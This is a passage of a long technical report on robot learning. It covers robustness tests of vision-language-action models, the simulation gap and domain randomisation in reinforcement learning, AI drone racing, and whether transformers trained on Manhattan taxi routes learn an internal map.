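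The figures for OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT come from Fei and colleagues, and those for X-VLA and π0.5 come from *ΔWAM* (2026). *ΔWAM* also presents a policy that learns to predict video as well as act, and it reaches 87.8% overall. *Leap-VLA* (2026) describes a model built for fast control. Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe FlowMem, which reuses stored computations from successful attempts, in *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models*. Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a policy up to a minute of video as memory in *SimpleMemVLA*. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) retrained and tested ABot-M0, an existing design, in *RoboSeed*.

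Many models still do poorly when the starting pose changes, but X-VLA succeeds from 89.7% of the changed poses. It fails more than three times in four when the camera moves. Leap-VLA handles a moved camera better than new lighting, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. Its score also fell from 80.4% at the easiest level to 53.3% at the hardest. A model's total score is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle any particular change. ABot-M0, for example, should work well in a factory where only the lighting varies, but not in one where people keep moving the camera.

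Some of the apparent progress may come from how researchers ran the tests. ΔWAM's comparison lists π0 twice, with the original total of 53.6% and a total of 69.4% from a rerun. In the rerun, success rose from 13.8% to 61.0% with a moved camera and from 6.0% to 40.8% with changed starting poses.

### Faults the camera cannot show

LIBERO-Plus mainly tests covariate shift. Cui and colleagues also tested concept shift by introducing faults that leave the images unchanged. In one, the calibration between camera and arm is wrong, so the arm carries out every command in a rotated direction. The first image is identical to the normal one. A 10-degree rotation reduced the eight models' average success rate from 93.2% to 75.2%, and a 25-degree rotation reduced it to 27.9%.

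The arm could in principle correct for this by looking and aiming again after each movement. If it starts 30 centimetres from a stationary cup and every movement is 10 degrees off, its first attempt ends 5.2 centimetres from the cup. Its second ends 0.9 centimetres away, within the gripper's margin of 2 centimetres. With an error of 25 degrees, it needs four attempts. Cui and colleagues replayed human demonstrations with the rotation cancelled out, and these worked about as often as they did on a normal robot, which confirmed that the tasks were still possible.

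X-VLA came close to this ideal, with a success rate of 96.8% averaged over all five levels of rotation, compared with 97.6% without the fault. Most of the other models output a displacement, such as "3 centimetres to the left", while X-VLA outputs the position the gripper should reach. Cui and colleagues suggest that a fixed target lets the robot keep correcting the remaining error, whereas errors in displacements can add up. This explanation is not certain, because X-VLA also differs in its training data and action chunk length.

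Timing faults can be worse. When the researchers slowed the control loop from 20 commands a second to 5, average success fell to 15.3%. The arm covers only about 17% of the commanded distance in a twentieth of a second, so the policies had learned to command large movements. In a fifth of a second it covers about 64%, so those commands make it overshoot.

The worn gripper was a mild fault in this simulation. Human demonstrations replayed with pads up to 25% smaller worked nearly as often as before, while oversized pads caused many more failures. The test changed the pads' size but not how slippery they were.

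### Whether varied training data removes the problem

More varied training data can fix some of these failures but may leave others largely in place. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful recordings, which they made with the same tools as the test. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, so training can largely remove even a severe weakness. Success from changed starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%, and overall success only from 67.9% to 79.5%.

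Cui and colleagues then ran their own tests on this retrained model. It did better than the ordinary OpenVLA-OFT when they changed the main camera's position, direction or lens. On everything else, the two models were within 2 percentage points of each other. That included changes to the wrist camera, which the extra training had not varied, so practice with one moving camera did not carry over to another camera on the same robot.

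The researchers tried to prepare OpenVLA-OFT for camera changes by fine-tuning it on demonstrations replayed under random camera setups. On two groups of short tasks, the fine-tuned model performed well with a moved camera but showed no improvement on faults the camera could not capture. Its success rate on long tasks fell to 69%, even when the test conditions were unchanged. A different mixture of data brought this back to 85% but lost most of the gains on camera changes.

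The benefits of changing a model's design also vary by condition. FlowMem's stored computations raised success by 8 percentage points when the camera was moved and by 11 with image noise, but by only 0.3 when the starting pose changed. *X-World* (2026), which builds a policy on a video model, reports 72.5% success with changed starting poses, compared with 31.9% for OpenVLA-OFT, but 16.1 points less than OpenVLA-OFT with noisy images.

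The best evidence for the reply is π0.5, which scores above 75% on every kind of change in LIBERO-Plus without training on any of them. Its broad training before LIBERO may have made it more generally robust than targeted fine-tuning would, though no experiment here isolates that cause. Extra images alone cannot help with concept shift. The policy needs practice in which the same command has different effects, as in simulators that randomise friction and motor strength, and a way to detect the difference while it runs.

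### Waiting scenes and a real robot

All these benchmarks are simulated, and in most of their tasks nothing moves until the robot touches it. Cui and colleagues had planned to include late commands among their faults. In a pilot, a 400-millisecond delay reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97% to 1%. They left the fault out of the benchmark because ordinary software can remove it by waiting until the arm is still and then replanning. That works in LIBERO, but a cup on the example belt keeps moving while the arm waits.

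Tang and colleagues also tested their reasoning model on a real two-armed robot that it had never controlled. The tasks were to lift one of ten objects by 10 centimetres and to push three blocks into a straight row with a set square. After practising both tasks in simulation on a different robot, the model succeeded in 18 of 30 trials. Before any RL, it had succeeded in none. A version trained only on LIBERO succeeded in 7, although the robot, the tasks and the real camera images were all new to it.

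A learned skill can therefore transfer to a different robot and from simulation to the physical world. With only 30 trials, though, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 42% to 75%. The researchers did not run a VLA on the same robot, so the trials don't show whether imitation learning would have done worse.

The robot also had as much time as it needed between movements. On a fast data-centre chip, the model reasons for about 4.3 seconds before each movement, during which a cup on the example belt would travel 86 centimetres. Reducing the reasoning shortens this to about 1.1 seconds, or 22 centimetres, but lowers the LIBERO-only version's success rate on the LIBERO tasks from 74.4% to 21.9%.

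## Reinforcement learning in simulation and on real machines

Tang and colleagues' reasoning model practised lifting objects and pushing blocks in a simulator before it moved a real robot. Most RL for robots starts in simulation because it takes an enormous number of trials. If the arm on the example belt needed five seconds for each pick, a million picks would take 58 days without a break, and someone would have to replace the crushed cups and worn motors. A simulator, a program that calculates how a machine and its surroundings move, can run faster than real time and in many copies at once, and its crashes damage no equipment.

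Guido de Croon, whose group at Delft University of Technology trained a champion drone, said that reinforcement learning needs "like millions of tries" (Live Science, *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*). His group's simulator ran very fast because it calculated physics but no camera images. The robotics company Figure gathered years' worth of simulated walking practice in a few hours (Lee, 2026, *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*).

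The drawback of training in simulation is that the policy learns to succeed in a simulator that never quite matches the real machine and its surroundings. Engineers call this difference the simulation gap.

### Where simulators go wrong

Gao and colleagues divide the gap into four parts. The examples from the belt are invented.

| Part of the gap | What the simulator gets wrong | Example on the belt |
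|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | How things move and respond to force | The gripper's pads never slip on a wet cup |
| Observation | What the sensors report | The camera image shows transparent cups clearly |
| Distribution | Which situations occur | Every cup arrives upright |
| Objective | What counts as success | A cup in the crate counts as packed even if it is crushed |

*Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot training data, finds that careful modelling and calibration can often fix errors in a simulated robot's geometry, such as the length of an arm or the limits of a joint. Errors in dynamics are harder to fix because current simulators only partly capture friction, contact, bending materials and slack in the gears.

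Simulators model contact imperfectly partly because they save computing time by replacing detailed shapes with simpler ones and checking for contact only at intervals, as *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) explains. If a gripper's finger moves at 10 centimetres a second and the simulator checks every 5 milliseconds, the finger travels half a millimetre between checks. It can therefore pass through the wall of a thin plastic cup before the simulator registers a touch and calculates a force to push it out. A real cup also flexes when the gripper squeezes it. Most simulators, however, treat objects as mainly rigid and simplify friction and softness, according to *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), which deals with robot hands.

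A real motor lags behind its command and may not respond at all to a very small one. According to *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, this mismatch can dominate a robot's behaviour even when the rest of the simulator is perfect. Engineers usually add random noise to sensor readings in training, but real sensor errors often depend on what the robot is doing and persist from one reading to the next. A policy trained only with simple noise may fail when it encounters these errors.

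### How training exploits simulator errors

RL suffers more from these errors than imitation learning does, because it selects for them. Let J_sim(π) be the score that a policy π earns in the simulator and J_real(π) the score it would earn on the real machine. Then

J_sim(π) = J_real(π) + e(π)

where e(π) is the simulator's error for that policy. Training raises J_sim, and it can do so either by finding a policy that really works better or by finding one for which the error is larger.

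Suppose people pick up cups by the middle, which works 90% of the time both in the simulator and on the real arm. Pinching the rim works 95% of the time in the simulator, where the gripper's pads never slip, but only 40% on the real arm. RL in the simulator will learn to pinch the rim. Imitation learning would copy the grip people use, and the simulator's error about pinching wouldn't affect it because nobody demonstrated a pinch.

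Even small, random errors have this effect. If 1,000 grips all succeed 80% of the time in reality, and a simulator's estimate for each is typically 5 percentage points too high or too low, the grip with the best simulated score will appear to succeed about 96% of the time. On the real arm, it will succeed 80% of the time like the rest. The overestimate grows with the number of grips the algorithm tries.

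Errors in the reward have the same effect. Gao and colleagues give the example of a simulator that counts a part as inserted once it reaches the right depth, even though it would not hold in a real fixture. An algorithm that maximises this reward gets no extra reward for finding an insertion that holds.

Lee describes a simulated hand that learned to hammer a nail by trial and error alone. It gripped the hammer more awkwardly than a person or a policy that combined RL with human demonstrations. People don't grip hammers this way, so nobody has tested the grip on a real one, though its awkwardness doesn't prove that the simulator was wrong.

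Conventional methods that use a model to optimise movement have a similar weakness. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) compared their RL-trained drone, Swift, with mathematical path planners. The planners matched or beat Swift when the physics was simplified and the drone's position was known exactly, but their performance collapsed when those assumptions failed. Planners that computed the whole path in advance were particularly sensitive to noise.

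### Domain randomisation

The usual defence is domain randomisation, which trains the policy in many slightly different simulators. The engineer first lists the quantities that the simulator may have wrong, such as a cup's weight, the friction of the pads and the lag of the motors, and chooses a range for each. At the start of every attempt, the program draws a value from each range and keeps it until the attempt ends. The policy makes its attempt without receiving these values, and the algorithm updates it as usual. Over many attempts, training maximises

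E_ξ [ J(π, ξ) ]

where ξ is one set of drawn values, J(π, ξ) is the expected reward in a simulator with those values, and E_ξ is the average over all the draws.

Randomising the simulator's physical parameters reduces the reward a policy can get by exploiting simulator errors. If the pinch grip works only when the friction coefficient is above 0.8, and the program draws coefficients uniformly between 0.4 and 1.0, the pinch fails in two-thirds of attempts and the ordinary grip earns more reward. A policy without memory cannot infer the hidden values as it moves, so training has to find one behaviour that works across the whole range.

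*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Delft group trained its drone in a simulator with widely varied physics. For M17, one of the group's fastest policies, the simulator varied the motors' top speed by up to a third and most other quantities, such as lift and drag, by 40%. A retrained version, M16, flew the group's fastest lap. The drone stayed stable during that lap even though the measured forces and motor speeds differed substantially from the standard model, sometimes by more than 30%.

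The group named each policy after its best time in seconds, and its most reliable one, M23, was also its slowest. M23 trained with mostly 50% variation and was about six seconds slower than a policy trained with narrower ranges. Most of that difference seems to come from how strongly the reward favoured speed, because M19 had nearly the same ranges as M23 but a different reward, and it was about four seconds faster.

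Randomisation covers only errors that the simulator can represent. Bahnam and colleagues ran each policy 100 times in a simulator with 30% variation, and every policy succeeded in about 90% of its runs. The simulated times closely matched the real ones, but the simulated crash rates were less accurate because the simulator did not model errors in the real drone's position estimates, which came from camera images. Randomising lift and drag over any range would not have reproduced those errors.

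Another approach is to measure the errors and add them to the simulator. Kaufmann and colleagues first trained Swift in an ordinary simulator, then flew it round the real track while a motion-capture system recorded its exact position. They compared the recordings with the simulator's predictions and the drone's own estimates, and found two kinds of error. The simulator's errors in physics were largely repeatable, so they added a correction based on the most similar recorded moments. The drone's errors in estimating its position were random, so they added a model that generates random errors of the right size for each part of the track. They then continued training Swift in the corrected simulator. This further training was essential to Swift's success, but the corrections apply only to that drone, its sensors and that track.

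### Robust RL and the price of caution

Domain randomisation maximises an average, so it can still produce a policy that fails badly in a rare condition. Robust RL instead chooses the policy that does best in its worst case:

π* = argmax_π min_{P ∈ U} E_{π,P} [ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

Here P is a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state after an action, and U is the set of transition models the engineer considers possible. For each policy, the inner part of the formula finds the model in U under which that policy earns the least reward. The outer part picks the policy for which this least reward is highest. RobustVLA applies the same idea to imitation learning by training on the small movement error that does the most harm.

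Suppose a wheeled robot carries full crates away from the belt at 2 metres a second. Its shortest stopping distance is

d = v² / (2μg)

where v is its speed, μ is the friction coefficient between wheels and floor, and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. On a dry floor with μ = 0.9, the robot can stop in 0.23 metres. On a wet floor with μ = 0.3, it needs 0.68 metres. If U contains both floors and the robot can't tell them apart, the robust policy brakes three times as early on every floor.

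Braking early adds about 0.23 seconds to each stop on a dry floor. If one floor in fifty is wet, a policy that maximises average reward will brake late unless the reward penalises a collision more than about 11 seconds of lost time (0.23 / 0.02). The robust policy brakes early however rare wet floors are, as long as the reward penalises a collision more than the delay.

Caution restricts the robot more when it has little warning or when U includes extreme cases. If people can step out from behind a shelf half a metre ahead, the robot can safely travel at 3.0 metres a second on the dry floor but only 1.7 on the wet one. Adding an icy floor with μ = 0.05 to U would lengthen the braking distance to 4.1 metres, and a robot that always left that much room could hardly work in a packing hall. If U excludes ice, the guarantee doesn't hold on ice.

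A robot that can measure friction could use the longer distance only on slippery floors. At the start of each trip, it could brake lightly and check whether its wheels slip, much as an arm can test-lift a cup.

### When training itself is brittle

RL can also fail during training. Each training run depends on a random seed, a number that determines the network's starting values and the chance events during practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson et al., 2018) drew attention to how much results could differ between runs that used the same algorithm and settings but different seeds. This variation makes it easy to overrate a method. If a method works with half of all seeds, a researcher who tries five has about a one-in-five chance of seeing it work at least four times.

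Noise makes training even less reliable. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, used soft actor-critic, the algorithm that Ramstedt and Pal tested with delays, to train simulated two-legged and four-legged robots to run and a simulated humanoid to walk. They added random errors either to every observation or to every action, and used five seeds for each setting.

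Mild observation noise badly impaired learning on the four-legged robot and the humanoid. Action noise caused a noticeable drop only at higher levels, although the two scales are not directly comparable. Some loss is unavoidable, since noisy observations partly hide the state. But Bordne and Biedenkapp also cite a 2022 experiment by Glossop and colleagues in which policies balanced a pole on a cart. Those trained with observation noise did worse at every noise level in testing than those trained without it.

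That appears to conflict with domain randomisation, which deliberately varies training conditions. One likely difference is that a randomised weight or friction value stays the same throughout an attempt, whereas observation noise changes at every step and corrupts the data the algorithm uses to learn what each action does.

Bordne and Biedenkapp examined two ways in which noise might disrupt learning. In one, the network gradually loses plasticity, which is its ability to fit new data, and remains too strongly shaped by the poor attempts it made early on. They measured plasticity by giving the network a small extra learning problem and calculating

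plasticity = (loss before − loss after) / loss before

so that a network that solves the whole problem scores 1 and one that learns nothing scores 0. On the four-legged robot, most of the runs that never improved on random behaviour had lost nearly all plasticity, and more noise produced more such runs.

The other failure is sudden. Soft actor-critic predicts how much reward will follow each action, and it trains those predictions partly on its own later predictions, so one overestimate can feed into the next and grow. This happened on the four-legged robot under heavy observation noise, and training did not recover.

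Resetting the networks every 200,000 steps, while keeping the recorded experience, helped with both problems. Averaged over the three tasks, the advantage of resetting grew with observation noise. But at the highest noise level, the humanoid did about equally badly with every method, and resetting did not improve the two-legged walker's final performance at any noise level. On the walker task, which was easier, noise helped the networks stay plastic. In simulation, engineers can avoid part of the problem by first training a teacher on exact states, but on a real machine, observations are noisy from the first attempt.

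### Drone races against human champions

Despite these difficulties, RL has produced machines that outperform the best people at drone racing. Small four-propeller aircraft fly through a series of gates at speeds that can exceed 100 kilometres an hour, and human pilots steer using video from the drone's camera. In 2022, the RL-trained drone Swift raced three champions on an indoor track with seven gates. It won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper, and its best race time was half a second faster than any pilot's.

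Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, and it could measure its own acceleration, which a pilot on the ground cannot feel. But its camera took only 30 images a second, while the pilots' cameras took 120. Swift lost ten races, four after colliding with the opponent, four after colliding with a gate, and two because it was slower. Kaufmann and colleagues note that human pilots can crash at full speed and carry on if the drone still works, whereas Swift had not learned to recover. Swift could also fail if a change in lighting altered the track's appearance.

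The Delft group's drone raced without motion capture, which Swift had depended on. At a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, teams could not use motion capture at any stage, and each drone had only one camera and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. The Delft drone flew two laps through 11 gates in 16.56 seconds, reached 28 metres a second and won a knockout tournament against three human world champions. The official results list no finishing time for its opponents in its three heats, or for the drone itself in the final, so it did not win every heat by finishing first. It was still clearly faster, as two of the pilots it beat took 19.71 and 20.74 seconds to finish other heats.

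In this system, RL trained only the policy, a tiny network with three layers of 64 neurons that turns an estimate of the drone's position and motion into motor commands 500 times a second. Separate software produces that estimate. A second network finds the gates in the camera image, and conventional calculations combine the gates' known size and position with the inertial readings.

Much of the drone's toughness came from this conventional part. In hard turns, the acceleration exceeded what the inertial sensor could measure, which threw off the position estimate and caused crashes. M17 completed two of four flights with the original software. The team then had the software replace implausible readings with accelerations calculated from a physical model, and the drone completed all three remaining flights. A bent camera cable also corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images on ten flights.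 The software rejected gate positions that did not match its predictions, and the drone finished the course with half its images damaged. It crashed on a flight with 75% damaged, after covering more than 25 metres without a usable image.

Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* reports that Minchan Kim, a world champion, beat an AI-piloted drone from the Technology Innovation Institute by five heats to four in January 2026. In the last heat, the drone clipped a gate and could not recover. Kim had often let it take an early lead and flown cleanly until it crashed. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the institute's team, said that unfamiliar lighting can affect the camera and disturbance from a nearby drone can upset the sensors. The team had trained its models with disturbances, but it discovered some problems only after a real flight.

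A one-heat margin is too small to show who is better, but the drones still lose in much the same way as Swift did. They fly faster than people but recover less well. Drones have become better at racing near each other. In 2025, the Delft drone could not detect other aircraft and flew into one in a four-drone race. In January 2026, the Delft group won the main multi-drone race, according to Business Wire's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026).

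### Why walking and racing transfer well

Walking is the other major success of training in simulation. Figure moved its policy from the simulator to a real humanoid, which walked, in the company's words, "with no tweaks or changes". Lee does not say how many trials there were or how often the robot fell, so his account does not show how reliable it was. Still, he includes running, jumping and dancing among the skills robots can now learn in simulation.

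In both walking and racing, engineers know the machine's body well and can measure it. The floor or the gates stay where they are, and a racing policy needs to work on only one track. Feedback is also fast enough to correct for small errors in the simulator's physics before their effects grow. At 28 metres a second, the Delft drone moves less than 6 centimetres between motor commands, and each gate is 1.5 metres wide.

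Handling objects is harder to simulate than walking because, as Brian Machado, the head of the robotics company Bracket Bot, tells Lee, "the floor doesn't do anything". A hammer twists in the hand, and its movement depends on friction at every point of the grip. Lee says that nobody can simulate ropes, balloons and half-full wine glasses accurately enough to train a robot either, and expects this to delay general-purpose robots by years.

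That may be too pessimistic about some tasks. Tang and colleagues' model succeeded in most of its real trials, and *Closing the Reality Gap* describes a robot hand that grasps objects with a policy trained in simulation. Neither result shows that simulated practice is enough for a fast belt, where a cup can tip or roll if the arm touches it slightly wrong, and the arm has little time to correct.

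### Learning on the machine itself

Training on the real machine removes the simulation gap, but each attempt takes real time. In *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery* (2025, revised 2026), Terpin and D'Andrea trained a policy to control how fast a cylinder spun in a tabletop water channel, where the flow is chaotic and hard to simulate. They rewarded it for either increasing or decreasing drag, the force of the flowing water on the cylinder. Each run consisted of 60 one-minute attempts, and they repeated every run ten times with the standard settings of DreamerV3, a general-purpose RL algorithm.

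Some policies received only the drag and the cylinder's motion. Others also received a detailed map of the flow behind the cylinder, which a camera and laser measured in real time.

| Goal | With the flow map | Without it | Best simple rhythm known beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce drag | 32.4% lower | 31.4% lower | 29.7% lower |
| Increase drag | 25.5% higher | 1.8% higher | 26.6% higher |

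An hour of practice was enough to match or slightly beat rhythms based on decades of research, but none of the ten runs learned to increase drag much without the map. Terpin and D'Andrea attribute this difference to timing. In 94% of the attempts they analysed, drag fell at first, even in most of those where it later rose. A policy learning to reduce drag is therefore rewarded straight away, while one learning to increase it is penalised before it can discover that the same movements increase drag later.

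The successful policies hardly needed the map once they had found the right movements. When the researchers replayed a recorded sequence of commands without sensors, drag rose by 23.2%. Extra information had harmed students that copied a better-informed teacher, because they never learned to act without it, but here it helped the algorithm find a movement that works without it. However, the replays all started from similar, settled water, and the researchers did not test them in disturbed flow.

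The water channel was unusually convenient for practice because the water needed only a minute to settle after each attempt and the drag sensor supplied the reward. The arm on the belt would need a person or another machine to put the cups back and check whether each one had reached the crate undamaged. At five seconds per pick, the arm could make 720 attempts in an hour. That is more than π∗0.6 made in a round of practice on most of its tasks, but π∗0.6 had already learned from demonstrations. An untrained policy might spend the whole hour knocking cups over.

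## Whether generative models learn how the world works

Engineers write a simulator's physics, so they can check and correct its rules. A generative model learns from recordings, and nobody specifies which rules it should learn. It may form an accurate world model, an internal representation of how its surroundings are laid out and how they change. Or it may learn only what usually happens next in a given situation.

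In familiar conditions, a robot arm with an accurate world model is hard to tell apart from one that has learned only the usual sequences. If a cup arrives upside down, the first arm could work out that the rim is now at the bottom, while the second would still reach for it at the top.

Researchers have used a street map to test whether generative models learn how the world works, because a street map is complete and exact. Nobody has a complete description of a packing hall to compare a robot's world model with.

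### Taxi routes through Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, trained on routes through Manhattan. Each route listed a start, a destination and a series of directions such as "north" or "southwest". The models never received the street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments.

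The researchers took the starts and destinations from taxi records but generated the routes between them as shortest paths, "noisy" shortest paths, or random walks. The noisy paths are the shortest after random changes to the street lengths, which imitate traffic.

| Training routes | Number of routes | Model's parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 89 million |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 1.5 billion |
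| Random walks | 91 million | 1.5 billion |

All three models proposed a legal next turn almost every time. When they produced whole routes between places that were not paired in training, 96% to 99% of the routes were valid. The model trained on shortest paths found the shortest route 97% of the time.

Legal turns are weak evidence that a model has learned a map, as Vafa and colleagues show with a version of Connect Four. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

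### Two tests for a map

The sequence compression test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two routes that end at the same place, as a correct map requires. Suppose one route goes north and then east, another goes east and then north, and both end at the same corner. If the model allows "north, north" after the first route but not after the second, it has failed to treat the two endpoints as the same place.

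The sequence distinction test looks for the opposite error. Suppose two corners both have a street going north. From the first, the taxi can go north twice, but from the second it reaches a dead end after one block. A single move north can't reveal the difference, so the test checks whether the model allows "north, north" from the first corner and rejects it from the second.

In the main experiments, a model counts as allowing a turn if it gives that turn a probability above 1%. To test compression, the researchers take a pair of routes, sample 30 continuations after one, and check whether the model allows every turn in them after the other. The pair fails if the model disallows any turn. The researchers score distinction by recall, the share of real differences between two places that the model reproduces, and precision, the share of the model's differences that are real.

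| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The random-walk model's compression score of 50% depends partly on the 1% threshold. With a threshold of 0.01%, the model scored 79% for compression and still scored at least 97% on both distinction measures. The shortest-path model stayed below 40% on all three measures.

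Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each model's routes implied. The random-walk model's map had streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. A map drawn from correct routes, with random errors added at the model's error rate, was much closer to the real one.

### Detours

The researchers then tested how well the models recovered from unplanned turns. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's proposed turn with a randomly chosen legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. The table gives the share of routes that remained valid.

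| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest-path routes in the training data averaged about 38 turns. If the tested routes were about as long, a 1% chance of a detour at each turn would leave 68% of them without a detour, which is almost exactly the share that stayed valid. One unexpected turn was therefore usually enough to make the route invalid.

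The press version of this result is inaccurate. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) quotes Vafa as saying that accuracy fell to 67% when the researchers closed 1% of the streets. In the published experiment, every street stayed open, and accuracy was 69% with random detours and 66% when the replacement was the legal turn that the model rated least likely. Closing a street would change the map, making some turns that were right in training wrong. The experiment only moved the taxi onto an ordinary street off its planned route, which makes the drop in accuracy more striking. The announcement also reports that detours made all the models fail, but the random-walk model hardly changed until the researchers replaced more than half its turns.

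Efficient routes contain few examples of what to do after a wrong turn, whereas random walks contain every kind of turn. Skilled demonstrations similarly contain few mistakes such as tipped cups. Models trained on the board game Othello showed the same pattern. When 10% of moves were replaced, a model trained on championship games produced a valid game 5% of the time, compared with 97% for one trained on synthetic games.

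### Inside the random-walk model

A model can contain a good map and still produce bad routes if it loses track of its position. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internals of the large random-walk model to see whether its bad routes came from a bad map or from losing track of its position.

At each step of a route, the network's internal state is a list of 1,600 numbers. For each intersection, the researchers averaged this list over many visits and subtracted the overall average to get a characteristic pattern. They then checked which pattern best matched the internal state on new routes. For 99.6% of intersections, the best match was the taxi's true position on at least 90% of visits.

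A readable pattern might still play no part in the model's decisions, so the researchers tested this by editing the pattern. They removed the pattern for the taxi's actual intersection and added the pattern for another intersection, one turn from the destination. The model then chose the turn that led to the destination from the new intersection in 93% of 200 trials, compared with none without the edit.

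The internal state also represented the street layout. A simple calculation on it predicted which intersection each legal turn would lead to, including turns the taxi didn't take, and was right 89% of the time. Another part of the state represented the direction of the destination. When Beckmann and colleagues removed this part, the taxi kept making legal turns but reached distant destinations only 23% of the time, down from 94%.

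The errors arose in tracking position. More than 4,500 patterns share a space with about 244 effective dimensions, so they overlap. If the signal for the true intersection weakens, the pattern for a wrong one can become stronger, and the model may propose a turn that is legal only at the wrong one. Most such slips are harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns, and the model soon recovers its position from earlier steps.

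Harmful slips were concentrated in steps where the taxi had made at least 60 turns and was still at least 20 turns from its destination, a situation that was rare in training. Such steps made up 0.1% of the steps in ordinary routes and 5.4% of those in the test that produced the strange map, but 57% of the illegal turns in that test.

Beckmann and colleagues then strengthened the correct position signal after every turn. The share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, which removed about two-thirds of the failures. In the hardest detour test, where 75% of turns were replaced by the least likely legal one, success rose only from 63% to 72%. Losing track of position therefore explains much of the strange map, but this fix left most of the detour failures in place.

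The evidence does not support explaining the collapse of the models trained on shortest paths in the same way, as a good map used badly. By the same measure, the researchers could reliably read only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-path model and 17.1% in the noisy one. Their calculation found the right next intersection 24% and 12% of the time, respectively. Neither model had a comparable map, though both had a compass.

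The variety of the routes is a more likely cause of the difference than the amount of training. The noisy shortest-path model was the same size as the random-walk model and processed more data in total, about 8.4 billion turns and place names compared with 4.7 billion.

A smaller random-walk model also improved in ways that the usual measure barely detected. After 10,000 training updates, its internal patterns gave the correct set of legal turns for 99% of intersections, but it completed only 29% of routes with heavy detours. After 300,000 updates, it completed 77% of those routes, while the figure for legal turns was still 99%. An engineer who stopped training when legal turns stopped improving would have missed most of the gain in robustness.

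### Training a model to predict its own next state

A transformer can look back at every earlier turn each time it chooses a new one, so ordinary training puts little pressure on it to maintain a summary of where the taxi is. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add that pressure. During training, a small second network f receives the transformer's internal state h_t and the next turn x_{t+1}, and predicts the state that will follow:

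ĥ_{t+1} = f(h_t, x_{t+1})

Training then reduces both the usual error in predicting turns and the difference between the predicted state ĥ_{t+1} and the actual next state h_{t+1}. The second network has no access to the route, so its prediction succeeds only if h_t already contains the information it needs. Teoh and colleagues prove that if training achieved both goals perfectly, h_t would be a belief state, containing everything in the history that helps to predict the future. Engineers can discard the second network after training, so the method need not add latency.

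They trained new models on the random-walk routes, with six passes through the data instead of one. With 75% of turns replaced at random, the new method kept 95% of routes valid, compared with 85% for ordinary training. Compression rose from 65% to 71%.

Not all of this gain is specific to the method. A model trained to predict several turns ahead also kept 95% of routes valid, although its compression score was only 64%. Even the ordinary model, with a smaller network and longer training than in the original study, did better than that study's 74%.

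Beckmann and colleagues compared the same two kinds of model on the harder detours, which use the least likely legal turn. The new method succeeded 78.5% of the time and ordinary training 77.5%. The new model lost its position less often, on 0.24% of steps compared with 0.56%, but it recovered within five steps only 77% of the time, compared with 91%. Multiplying how often each model lost its position by how often it failed to recover within five steps gives about 5 such failures per 10,000 steps for both, which may be why their success rates were so close. Neither group tried the method on shortest paths, which most need a better world model.

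### What a city without sensors can show about robots

The taxi models received every turn exactly, the streets never changed, and nothing moved while the computer worked, so noise, latency and wear cannot have caused the models' performance to collapse after a detour. The study shows that narrow training can make a generative model brittle even with perfect information and unlimited time.

The taxi study cannot show how much of a robot's brittleness comes from failing to learn how the world works. A taxi model must infer its position from a list of turns, while a robot arm receives new images that may show where the cup is, which should make it easier for the arm to recover. But those images may be noisy or late, and positions and forces vary continuously instead of coming from a fixed list. The taxi models were also trained from scratch, unlike most vision-language-action models.

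### Video models that predict what an action will do

Some generative models predict physical events directly, by producing video. From an image and an instruction or planned movement, they generate the frames that might follow. According to *RoboWM-Bench* (2026), roboticists increasingly use these models as simulators, planners and sources of training data. The arm on the example belt could generate videos of three possible grasps and carry out the one whose video ends with the cup in the crate. If the model shows a cup rising before the fingers touch it, the arm may choose a grasp that fails.

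Earlier tests such as Physics-IQ, which compares generated video with real physical experiments, cover video in general. *WorldPhy* (Chu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) focuses on robotics. The researchers gave 13 models the same 300 starting images and instructions, such as to stack or grasp an object. People with robotics experience had judged about 2,000 generated videos on six physical criteria and on whether they followed the instruction. The researchers used those judgments to train an AI judge, which then scored every model. The table gives the share of videos that passed four of the seven criteria.

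| Model | Follows the instruction | Nothing passes through anything else | Contact causes movement | Support and motion are plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
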